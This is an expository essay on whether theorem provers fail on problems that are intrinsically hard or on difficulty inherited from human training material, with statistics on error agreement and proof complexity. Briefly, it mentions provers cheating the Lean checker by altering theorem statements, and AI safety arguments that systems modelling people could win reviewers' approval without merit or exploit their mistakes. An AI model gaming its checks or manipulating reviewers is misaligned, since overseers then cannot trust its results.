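# Intrinsic Mathematical Hardness and Human-Specific Difficulty in Studies of Theorem Provers

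## Formal provers, shared failures and the competing explanations

A formal prover is a computer program that searches for mathematical proofs in a language strict enough for a computer to check every step. Formal provers and human mathematicians often fail on the same problems. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) and ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) each present a prover that eventually proved the first five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, but not the sixth. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of a 2025 by 2025 grid (Chen, *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, 2025). Of the 630 human contestants, 569 scored zero on it and six solved it fully, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the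 International Math Olympiad* (2025).

The overlap has two competing explanations, though both can apply to the same problem. Most provers learn from material that people made, so they may have picked up human habits and blind spots. Alternatively, some problems are hard for anything that reasons, because the proofs are long, the search is deep, or the solution needs an abstraction that nobody has supplied.

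Here, a shared failure is a problem that both the prover and a human comparison group fail to solve under stated limits. The choice of group matters, since the typical contestant failed to solve problem 6 but the best six solved it. The limits matter too. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates problem 1 as the easiest of the six for people, but Seed-Prover finished its proof of that problem only after the contest deadline, so the result counts as a failure under the contest's time limit and a success under a longer one.

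### How a formal prover works

Lean is a programming language in which people and programs can write definitions, theorems and proofs, and it checks whether each proof establishes its theorem. Most work in Lean builds on Mathlib, a large shared library of human-written definitions and theorems. Lean presents the statement to be proved as a goal, and the prover responds with a tactic, a short command that transforms the goal. For example, to prove that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*, a prover can use the induction tactic. This replaces the goal with two others, that 0 + 0 = 0 and that 0 + (*n* + 1) = *n* + 1 on the assumption that 0 + *n* = *n*. Further tactics prove each of these, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

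To prove a goal, the prover needs only one tactic that works, but a tactic works only if the prover can then prove every subgoal it creates.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover whose workings are easy to see. A single neural network proposes tactics for a goal and estimates how many layers of proof remain below it. Lean runs each proposed tactic immediately, and the search discards the invalid ones. The search then expands the branches that look most promising, and it can return to an earlier goal to try new tactics. In training, the reward for finding a proof is minus the depth of the proof tree, which favours short proofs that split into independent parts.

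Aristotle also searches for proofs step by step, using a model with over 200 billion parameters. In addition, a language model drafts a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, breaks it into lemmas and translates the lemma statements into Lean. Aristotle then searches for proofs of these lemmas. If it still can't prove the main theorem, it keeps the lemmas it has proved and drafts new ones.

Seed-Prover writes a whole proof at once, submits it to Lean and revises it in response to the error messages. In training, it receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reduces this design to a simple loop in which a general-purpose language model proposes a proof, the compiler checks it, and the model uses notes on what went wrong in its next attempt. The loop was tested on 100 problems from the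 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Revision after feedback improved results the most over independent single attempts, and tools for searching Mathlib added less.

Checking proofs with Lean is attractive for studying difficulty because the result does not depend on a human marker's taste, but it requires some care. Kripner and Straka found that a common interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they recheck every final proof as standalone Lean code. Requena and colleagues add a second language model to look for altered theorem statements and other ways of cheating the compiler.

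A search could go on indefinitely, so every experiment sets a budget in attempts, hours or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The budgets vary enormously. Seed-Prover's light setting makes 8 to 16 attempts, each with up to 8 to 16 revisions, and finishes within two hours. Its heavy setting begins with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, tries to prove or refute each one, and runs for days. Of the four IMO problems that Seed-Prover proved in Lean, three needed the heavy setting. (A separate geometry program handled the fifth.)

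### Where human material enters

The checker applies fixed logical rules, but people made nearly everything around it. Their material reaches a prover by at least six routes.

- The library. By Kripner and Straka's count, Mathlib offers more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. Its contributors decided which topics to cover and in what generality. Where the library is thin, the prover has more to build: the Harmonic Team found that theorems about sparsely developed notions force the system to assemble higher-level constructions from long chains of basic commands.
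- Problem statements. People translated the 2025 IMO problems into Lean by hand for both Aristotle and Seed-Prover. For training, where the numbers are too large for that, Harmonic built a system that translates problems automatically.
- Proofs. NanoProof learns from 92,927 proof trees that Kripner and Straka extracted from Mathlib. Later it trains on proofs it has found itself, with a fraction of the human-written ones still mixed in. Seed-Prover's training prompts sometimes include proofs and hints in ordinary language.
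- Tactics. A tactic packages a pattern of reasoning that somebody thought worth automating, so the tactic library helps to determine what counts as one step. Requena and colleagues traced the largest sources of error in their prover's attempts to Mathlib theorems and tactics that the model misidentified or misused.
- Pretraining text. Aristotle began as a pretrained large language model. NanoProof starts from general mathematical text before it moves on to Lean code. Kripner and Straka point out that outsiders cannot audit the undisclosed text behind the large models on which many stronger provers rest.
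- The choice of benchmark. MiniF2F, a standard test, consists of 488 problems from olympiads and undergraduate courses. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) draws attention to a feature of such contests: their setters deliberately avoid problems that require particular research papers, whereas research usually depends on combining many papers.

In the opening example, Seed-Prover may have missed problem 6 before its formal prover had anything to prove. Myers (2025) notes in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five non-geometry problems that year asked contestants to determine something, such as a number or a set of functions. A Lean theorem has to state the answer before anyone can prove it, so both teams first had a language model suggest candidate answers. ByteDance reports formal searches for problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 only, and Epoch AI infers from the lack of partial credit that no language model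 found the right answer to problem 6.

Using benchmarks to compare prover failures with human ones also becomes harder as provers improve. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists one prover that solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam and two that solved all 12. Contests at that level now leave few prover failures to compare. The remaining failures increasingly come from research mathematics, where there are few people to compare against and the library of formalized mathematics is often incomplete.

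Reinforcement learning, the stage at which a prover trains on its own successes, weakens some of these influences. The rewards for NanoProof and Seed-Prover depend on whether Lean accepts the proof, and in NanoProof's case on its depth, but not on how closely it resembles a human one. Harmonic keeps more of the human influence, because when a training problem comes with an informal proof, a judge filters out formal proofs that do not follow it. In either case, this training can reinforce only proofs that the prover finds. Kripner and Straka consider earlier training on human material necessary because producing valid and varied tactics is already a challenge. If training on human proofs makes an approach very improbable, the prover may never try it often enough to earn a reward.

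A symbolic prover runs on hand-written search rules and learns nothing from human proofs, so it cannot pick up human-specific difficulty from training proofs or pretraining text. It may still use a human-written library, and people still choose its test problems.

### Intrinsic, human-specific and inherited difficulty

Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), a commentary by the company whose AxiomProver attempted the 2025 Putnam, concludes that the problems that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for machines, and that nobody yet has a good theory of what makes problems hard for machines. Comparing the two kinds of difficulty requires at least separate names for their sources.

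Intrinsic hardness comes from a problem's logical structure and affects every reasoner in a stated class. Suppose the shortest proof of a theorem in some proof system takes a million steps. No prover limited to that system and a thousand steps can prove the theorem, whatever it learned from. The class must be stated because a reasoner that can introduce a well-chosen new definition might have a far shorter proof, so the theorem need not be hard for it.

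Human-specific difficulty comes from human memory, attention, habits or schooling, so another reasoner need not share it. For example, almost everyone learns the routine procedure for multiplication at school, but few people can multiply two thirty-digit numbers without paper, because they can't hold the intermediate results in mind. A computer can do it instantly.

Inherited difficulty is human-specific difficulty that a prover acquires by learning from human-made material. For example, a proof might depend on an unusual substitution that mathematicians rarely think of and so rarely write down. A model trained on their proofs might give that step a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the search samples 100 tactics at the crucial goal, the chance that the substitution appears is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100, or about 1 per cent, even if the proof is only three lines long. A program that tried every permitted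 substitution in alphabetical order might find it within seconds. If the proof needs two such steps, with the same sampling at each, the learned prover's chance of finding both drops to about 1 in 10,000.

These cases look identical in a table of results, since each appears as a problem without a proof. Formalization adds a difficulty that only the prover faces, because it must state and justify in a proof language what people accept informally. ByteDance found that some of the most challenging MiniF2F problems for Seed-Prover were school-contest questions that are fairly straightforward in prose, and cautioned that hardness ratings for human contestants may not match difficulty in Lean. Even when a prover fails on a problem that people also find hard, the extra work of formalization may have caused the failure, so provers and people can struggle with the same problem for different reasons.

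### The interest for AI safety

The source of a prover's difficulties is relevant to a proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to put more effort into systems that work without models of people, including models of human preferences, approval and other aspects of human thought and behaviour.

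Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns independent audits. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and the human reviewers like the result. If the system knows nothing about its reviewers, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it has a model of them, the design may have won approval partly by suiting their judgement, and their approval is weaker evidence the more a design can look good to them without being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They also worry about manipulation, because a system that can predict which mistakes people make and what they overlook is already close, in its design, to one that exploits those mistakes.

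Theorem proving is among their examples of complex tasks that one can specify independently of people. But they add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. This applies to the benchmark route described above.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, proposed a related approach called STEM AI in 2020. Developers would train a system purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to verify that it considers nothing else. Such a system would have much less knowledge to draw on if it tried to deceive people. Hubinger also noted the drawback that many valuable tasks involve people, and a system that cannot think about them could not help directly with making later AI systems safe.

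Rohin Shah questioned the strategy in a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant. He thought the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task and much less on who supplies the feedback. He also thought most successful systems will probably learn general reasoning from people, because that is so much easier than learning it from scratch. Giving up human models could also mean giving up human oversight of how a system reasons. The two agreed that feedback on results alone can be fairly independent of people, while feedback on the reasoning process is likely to bring in a lot of information about them.

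Formal provers fall on both sides of that line. Lean's proof checking gives nearly pure feedback on results, but most provers are first trained on human proofs, which record how people reason. If much of a prover's difficulty turned out to be inherited from those proofs, current training for mathematics would be less free of human influence than these proposals assume.

### Sharing a difficulty without modelling people

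It would still not follow that the prover represents human minds. A gap in the library can make problems that people find hard also hard for the prover, even if the prover has no model of people.

Suppose nobody has developed the theory of a certain kind of tiling in Mathlib. A mathematician working in Lean and the prover must both build that theory before starting on the theorem, and both run out of time. A symbolic prover with the same library can fail at the same point, though it has learned nothing from anybody. The gap in the library carries some information about people, because it reflects what Mathlib's contributors had found worth writing up. But that information would help little in predicting what a reviewer will believe or miss, which is the ability that worries Kumar and Garrabrant.

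Conversely, a prover that began as a general language model may have learned a lot about people and still prove theorems differently from the way people do. Aristotle's solution to problem 1 of the 2025 IMO is a mild example. Most people would use the geometrically obvious fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is awkward to justify in Lean. Aristotle instead used permutations that leave no element in place, and the Harmonic Team had seen few human proofs like it.

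Inherited difficulty is harder to interpret. A model that has absorbed mathematicians' habits has in some sense learned how they work, and one could perhaps use it to predict what they will try next. But a tally of solved and unsolved problems cannot show whether the model represents those habits as facts about people or merely has them, because that depends on its internal workings.

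## Why agreement between failures proves little by itself

Intrinsic hardness can make a prover and a mathematician fail on the same problems, even if the prover has learned nothing from people. The most careful studies of this effect tested image classifiers, language models and ordinary software, not formal provers. Their arithmetic applies directly to provers, but their measured values may not.

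### Agreement beyond chance

Some agreement is inevitable. If a person and a prover each solve 90 per cent of a set of problems, they will both succeed on most of them whatever methods they use. Error consistency is the agreement between two solvers' successes and failures beyond what their overall accuracies predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists had long used to compare raters. If the two solvers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and succeed independently, they should agree on this share of the problems:

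expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa compares this with the agreement that researchers observe:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 0 means the solvers agree no more often than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same problems.

Suppose that half of a benchmark's problems are easy, so that a person fails each with probability 0.1, and half are hard, so that a person fails each with probability 0.9. A prover has the same failure rates, but it has learned nothing from people, and its result on any given problem is independent of the person's. On an easy problem, both succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82 per cent of the time. On a hard problem, the two probabilities are reversed, so the rate of agreement is the same. Each solves half of the benchmark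 overall, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64, even though the prover inherited nothing from people.

The formula goes wrong here because it uses only the average accuracies. It removes the agreement that comes from both solvers being good or bad overall, but not the agreement that comes from some problems being harder than others.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa equals the probability of copying in a model where the second solver either copies the first one's result or responds at random with the same accuracy. Under this model, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that the prover copied 64 per cent of its results from the person, although in the example it copied none. The proof is correct, but its model assumes that all problems are equally difficult.

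### An earlier version of the problem in software

Engineers met the same difficulty when they tried to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write several versions of it. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together on only one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. For each input they considered the proportion of all potential programmers whose program would fail on it, which later writers call the input's difficulty. Even if the teams never communicate, the probability that two versions both fail on a random input is

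(mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The versions fail independently only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. In the benchmark example above, difficulty has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16, so both solvers fail on 41 per cent of the problems instead of the 25 per cent expected if they failed independently.

The variance matters even more when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five possible inputs, in which an average program fails 0.58 per cent of the time. Two independently written programs fail together about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The paper also reviews a well-known experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the experimenters ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far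 too often for their failures to be independent.

People and provers resemble programmers who use two different methods. In this case, the covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance can be positive, zero, or, if one method tends to have trouble where the other does not, negative. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, shows that kappa is a rescaled covariance.

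But a positive covariance doesn't show what caused it. All the programmers in those experiments were human, so the "difficulty" of an input reflected both the logic of the task and the mistakes human programmers tend to make. Littlewood and colleagues state explicitly that this difficulty depends on how the versions were developed.

### A linear model of inheritance

A simple model separates the ingredients. Let *I* be a problem's intrinsic hardness, *H* its human-specific difficulty and *M* the difficulty that only the machine faces, such as formalization cost. Then

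human difficulty = *I* + *H*

prover difficulty = *I* + λ*H* + *M*

where λ is the degree of inheritance. A prover with λ = 0 has inherited none of the human-specific difficulty, and one with λ = 1 has inherited all of it.

Assume that *I*, *H* and *M* are independent and that each has variance 1. The covariance between human and prover difficulty is then 1 + λ, since they share all of *I* and a fraction λ of *H*. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

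correlation = (1 + λ) / √(2(2 + λ²))

The correlation with people is 0.50 when λ = 0 and about 0.82 when λ = 1, so even a prover that has inherited nothing shows a substantial correlation.

A single correlation can't determine both the amount of inheritance and the importance of intrinsic hardness. Inferring strong inheritance from a correlation of 0.82 requires knowing the variances, and nobody knows them. If the variance of *I* were about 4.4 times that of *H* and of *M*, the correlation would be 0.82 even with λ = 0.

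The assumption that *I* and *H* are independent is doubtful too. Long proofs strain human memory, so *H* probably tends to increase with *I*. The failures of a prover with no memory problem would then correlate with human failures more strongly than the model predicts, again without the prover having inherited any human-specific difficulty.

### Controlling for an imperfect measure

One remedy is to measure intrinsic hardness, perhaps by the length of the shortest known proof, and compare people with provers after controlling for it. The usual tool is a partial correlation, the correlation that remains after subtracting from both variables what the control predicts. If the control were *I* itself, the partial correlation at λ = 0 would be exactly zero.

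In practice researchers have only a proxy, which is *I* plus some error. The proxy's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from *I*. At a reliability of 0.5, the error has as much variance as *I*, and the proxy correlates at 0.5 with human difficulty and at 0.5 with prover difficulty. With λ = 0 these two also correlate at 0.5 with each other, so the partial correlation is

(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

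A researcher who mistook the proxy for *I* itself would conclude that λ is about 0.35, when it is zero. Better proxies reduce this error only slowly, and at a reliability of 0.8 the partial correlation is still 0.17.

| Degree of inheritance, λ | Correlation with no control | After controlling for *I* itself | After controlling for a proxy with reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
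| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. The two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the relationship, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a partial correlation of 0.33. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious relationship in 92 per cent of the runs.

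More data makes this worse, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In one of their calculations, with 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and measures with a reliability of 0.4, the false-positive rate is 76 per cent instead of the intended 5. They recommend structural equation models, which account explicitly for measurement error but depend on a sound estimate of the proxy's reliability.

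Error in a control variable does not always inflate the result. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026), a guide to analysing badly measured variables, notes that the direction of the bias depends on how the variables vary together. In studies of provers, the length of a human-written proof partly reflects what people find natural, so it contains some *H* as well as *I*. Controlling for it would remove some of the inheritance that the researcher wants to detect, which could bias the result downward.

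### How researchers estimate human difficulty

The simplest human difficulty score is the fraction of people who failed a problem, but that depends on who tried it. A problem that only the strongest students attempt can look easier than one that everybody attempts. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's abilities and problems' difficulties together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, write the basic model as

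probability that solver *j* succeeds on problem *i* = σ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the solver's ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The discrimination *a*ᵢ sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A larger *d*ᵢ means an easier problem. Testers often report difficulty as −*d*ᵢ/*a*ᵢ, the ability at which a solver has an even chance of success. Fitting the model typically means finding the abilities, discriminations and difficulties that make the table of successes and failures most probable. Simpler versions give every problem the same discrimination, and more elaborate ones add a chance of guessing correctly.

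Such scores can cover large collections. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) uses them to judge language models' predictions of difficulty for 1,031 questions from Brazil's national exam. Such scores are less informative for very easy or very hard problems. For example, the exact position of problem 6 from the 2025 IMO would depend heavily on the few contestants who made progress on it.

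A fitted difficulty depends on both the problem and the population attempting it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares difficulties for the same questions in different languages, using language models as the solvers. For school mathematics, the difficulty rankings in two languages correlated at only about 0.5 on average. Some of that shortfall may be estimation error, but such scores seem unlikely to measure the mathematics alone. In the linear model, human test results estimate *I* + *H*, and collecting more of them will not isolate *I*.

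Jo and colleagues show how much question difficulty can affect conclusions about agreement. To study whether AI models agree with one another suspiciously often, they began with 72 language models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When their baseline allowed only for each model's ability, the models appeared strongly correlated. When it also allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared and some correlations turned slightly negative.

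Jo and colleagues estimated the questions' difficulties from the same models' answers, so those estimates cannot show that the questions alone explain the agreement. When they fitted the baseline to OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation among those models shrank to noise, and it grew again as they added models from other developers. With only one family in the data, the baseline counted whatever was hard for that family as hard in general. Similarly, if every theorem prover in a sample learned from human proofs, the difficulty they all inherited could be mistaken for intrinsic hardness.

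Jo and colleagues also prove the more general result that, for any pattern of joint successes and failures, some set of hidden problem properties makes all the solvers independent once those properties are taken into account. A sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can therefore account for any agreement. They conclude that researchers should decide what the baseline may account for on theoretical grounds, and not by fit alone. In a second collection of 451 mostly open models, they found clusters that matched the models' developers more closely than the subjects the models were good at, and took this as evidence of some real shared behaviour.

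### Which problems enter the comparison

People mostly choose benchmark problems that somebody can solve. Contest setters, for example, only use a problem once they have a solution. Benchmarks are therefore unlikely to include problems that are easy for a machine but beyond any person, although such problems would be some of the best evidence for human-specific difficulty.

Suppose this selection admits a problem to the benchmark only if *I* + *H* is below some limit. Problems with high intrinsic hardness are then included only if they suit people unusually well. As a result, *I* and *H* are negatively correlated within the benchmark, even if they are independent across all possible problems, and the linear model's figures no longer hold.

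The correlation also depends on the range of difficulty among the test problems. If the variables are normally distributed and selecting problems by human difficulty halves its standard deviation, the model's correlation drops from 0.50 to 0.28 at λ = 0 and from 0.82 to 0.58 at λ = 1. Doubling the standard deviation instead raises the correlation at λ = 0 to 0.76. So a prover with no inheritance, tested on everything from school exercises to olympiad problems, could show a higher correlation than a prover with full inheritance tested on a narrow set of contest problems.

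Anecdotes have a cruder selection bias. Problem 6 attracted attention because people and provers both failed on it. To calculate even a kappa, one also needs the problems that both solved and those that only one solved.

### What vision researchers found

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image classifiers (convolutional neural networks) trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. In the main experiments, ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Some images were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

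On the 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331, while people and ResNet-50, a standard network, had a kappa of only 0.068. The networks agreed with one another far more than with people, and one pair with quite different designs reached 0.793 on line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. They were more careful about inferring a shared strategy from similar errors. Such errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not establish one, just as two sorting algorithms can return identical lists by entirely different steps.

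Inferences from low agreement also need to account for accuracy because, as Klein and colleagues stress, kappa cannot be high when two solvers have very different accuracies. In the shape-recognition results that Geirhos and colleagues list, people were right on about 78 per cent of the conflicting images and ResNet-50 on 18 per cent. Kappa therefore could not have exceeded about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 was more than half of the possible maximum.

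Klein and colleagues also calculated the confidence intervals that earlier work had often omitted. With 400 trials, the interval around a kappa of 0.5 is still about 0.2 wide. They reanalysed a later benchmark of 52 vision models and found that people do agree more with each other than with the models, but the data could not separate neighbouring models in the ranking. They advise at least 1,000 trials per solver, with accuracies near 75 per cent and no higher than 90 per cent.

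That standard would be hard to meet in comparisons between people and formal provers. MiniF2F is about half that size, and a single year's Putnam is far smaller. Kappa is also limited when a prover solves many more problems than people do. If people solve half of a benchmark and a prover solves 95 per cent, kappa cannot exceed 0.10, even if people also failed on every problem the prover missed. If a prover solves everything, as two did on the 2025 Putnam, kappa is zero as long as people missed something.

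Newer vision models agree more closely with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test using heavily distorted images, reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, which studied how people and models group visual elements, the strongest general-purpose models reached kappas of 0.54 to 0.59 with people, compared with 0.489 for an average pair of people. All of these values are below the 0.64 that the two-level benchmark produced without any inheritance.

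Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested whether the images were responsible for agreement among models. They first trained variants of one network, changing its architecture, its optimiser, the order of its training data or its random starting point. Whatever they changed, kappa with the original network stayed around 0.7. They then compared eleven models that differed much more. At least ten of the eleven classified 46.0 per cent of the ImageNet test images correctly, and at least ten misclassified another 11.5 per cent. Only the remaining 42.5 per cent could reveal much about differences between the models.

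When Meding and colleagues removed these "trivial" and "impossible" images, agreement dropped sharply, and for many pairs of models kappa approached zero. This is good evidence that the mixture of images had produced most of the agreement, but the size of the drop is somewhat misleading, because discarding images on which nearly all models agree is bound to reduce agreement. With just two models, it would leave only disagreements. Meding and colleagues reply, correctly, that pairs could still have agreed on the remaining images, but choosing the images with one set of models and measuring agreement with another would be cleaner. A study of provers could do the same with its problems.

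"Impossible" here means impossible for those eleven models, and does not imply intrinsic hardness, since people had supplied the correct labels. When shown one trivial and one impossible image, people picked the one that was easier for the networks 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Impossible images more often contained several kinds of object or showed something in an odd way. This suggests that some of the same features make an image hard for both people and networks, but a person can recognise that a network is likely to mislabel a cluttered picture without finding it hard to label themselves.

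The same ambiguity appears in numerical reasoning by language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. For an average pair of models, the mean errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme questions. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. The study lists similar training text, properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. A check of the key flagged only 5.5 per cent of the questions, and removing them made little difference. The correlations are equally compatible with either of the remaining explanations, the training text or the questions themselves.

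## What makes a theorem hard for any reasoner

Mathematical logic describes some sources of intrinsic hardness directly, whereas measures of agreement can't isolate it. A theorem may have no short proof, it may have a short proof that lies deep in a branching search, or it may have a manageable proof only for a reasoner who has the right lemma or definition. The results below on proof length and removing lemmas are theorems, so they hold for any formal prover working in the relevant proof system.

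### Proof length

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that moving to a stronger proof system, one with more powerful axioms or rules of inference, can shorten some proofs enormously. One example is moving from ordinary arithmetic to a system that can also reason about sets of numbers. For every computable function *f*, however fast it grows, both systems prove some theorems that have a proof of some length *k* in the stronger system but no proof shorter than *f*(*k*) in the weaker one.

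A self-referential sentence shows how a short statement can have only long proofs in a given system. Let *G* state that *G* has no proof in system *S* with fewer than a million symbols. If *G* did have such a proof, *S* would prove something that a finite check refutes, and *S* would be inconsistent. So if *S* is consistent, *G* is true, and any proof of *G* in *S* has at least a million symbols. *S* can prove *G* by checking that no string of fewer than a million symbols is a proof of it. A stronger system that can prove the consistency of *S* can prove *G* with the short argument just given. Replacing "a million" with a far larger number barely lengthens *G*.

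Mathematicians rarely want to prove sentences like *G*. In *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) make the same complaint about a related result, in which a short proof shows that a sentence is provable although every proof of the sentence itself is astronomically long. They call such sentences contrived.

More ordinary statements can have very long proofs too. Presburger arithmetic deals with whole numbers, order and addition, but not multiplication. It can express, for instance, that every number is even or odd: for every *x* there is a *y* such that *x* = *y* + *y* or *x* = *y* + *y* + 1. An algorithm can decide every statement in this language. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some constant *c* > 0, any such algorithm takes more than

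2^(2^(*cn*)) steps

on some statement of length *n*, for every sufficiently large *n*. If *c* were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could require 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308, and every ten further symbols would square that number.

The bound also covers algorithms that may guess, so it applies to proofs. If every true statement had a fairly short proof, an algorithm could guess the proof and check it faster than the bound allows. Fischer and Rabin showed that, for any set of axioms that a computer can recognise efficiently, some true statements of Presburger arithmetic have shortest proofs that are doubly exponential in the length of the statement.

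Worst-case bounds can be a poor guide to the difficulty of the problems people pose. Euclidean geometry translates into a decidable theory for which Fischer and Rabin proved an exponential lower bound, yet a specialised program solved the geometry problem at the 2025 IMO.

#### The pigeonhole principle

If 11 pigeons occupy 10 holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. People see this by counting. Propositional logic has only true-or-false variables and connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". To state this fact in it, one can use 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, each true when that pigeon is in that hole. One then writes 561 clauses, which require every pigeon to have a hole and forbid any two pigeons to share one. A proof of the fact derives a contradiction from these clauses.

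Resolution, the method behind many symbolic provers, has a single rule, which infers "*A* or *B*" from "*A* or *p*" and "*B* or not *p*". In 1965 its inventor, Alan Robinson, described it as "machine-oriented, rather than human-oriented". Twenty years later, Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with the number of holes. Faster hardware or a better choice of clauses cannot avoid this, because no short resolution proof exists.

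Stronger proof systems have short proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Stephen Cook found one in 1976 by letting resolution introduce definitions. The argument assumes that there is one more pigeon than there are holes and that no two pigeons share a hole. It then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If a remaining pigeon was in the last hole, that pigeon moves to the removed pigeon's hole. This smaller arrangement still has one pigeon too many and no shared holes. Repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction. Cook's definitions describe each smaller arrangement in terms of the previous one, and the length of the whole proof grows only polynomially with the number of pigeons.

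The pigeonhole principle is intrinsically hard for provers confined to resolution, but easy for people and Lean provers, which can use counting arguments. Complexity theorists widely believe that every proof system for propositional logic has hard cases of its own. This claim is equivalent to the conjecture that the complexity classes NP and coNP differ, which would imply that P and NP differ.

#### Known proofs and shortest proofs

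For most theorems of interest, mathematicians know only the length of the shortest proof found so far, which can be far longer than the shortest possible proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), other researchers at the company published a version with about 76,000 lines. A researcher who measured intrinsic hardness by the length of the first proof would have overestimated even the shortest known length by a factor of more than 200.

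### Search depth

Suppose a prover chooses among 50 options at each step, and the proof takes 10 steps. There are

50^10 ≈ 9.8 × 10^16

possible paths. At a million paths per second, trying them all would take about 3,100 years. Now suppose the prover knows a lemma exactly halfway along. It can look for a five-step proof of the lemma and then for a five-step proof of the theorem from the lemma, which gives

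2 × 50^5 ≈ 6.3 × 10^8

paths, or about ten minutes of work.

Most of the difficulty is now in finding the lemma. If the prover has to guess it, each wrong candidate can take another ten minutes, and after about 156 million candidates the lemma no longer saves any time.

Fifty options may be an underestimate. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) counts 7,053 distinct tactics in 79,910 proofs, although the three most common make up 38.5 per cent of uses. Many tactics also need an argument, such as the name of a Mathlib theorem. Training helps by ranking the options. If a learned prover always has the right tactic among its top five, the search for a ten-step proof has fewer than ten million paths. But the ranking can also hurt, as in the earlier example of the unusual substitution.

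The ten-step example also shows that a theorem can have a short proof and still be hard to prove. Cap sets are a real case. A cap set here is a collection of eight-entry lists of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. To prove that a cap set of size 512 exists, it is enough to write one down. Any two lists determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple, so checking the proof means looking up one list for each of the 130,816 pairs. But the cap set has to be found among more than 10^1975 collections.

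The largest known example had 496 lists until FunSearch found one with 512. FunSearch has a language model repeatedly propose small programs that construct cap sets, and Dean and Naibo recount that this search took about 2.5 million rounds. FunSearch is not a formal prover, but anyone searching for a proof of this kind faces the same difficulty, because a candidate is easier to check than to find.

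Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that no efficient algorithm can always find a resolution proof of roughly the shortest length unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

### Lemmas and definitions

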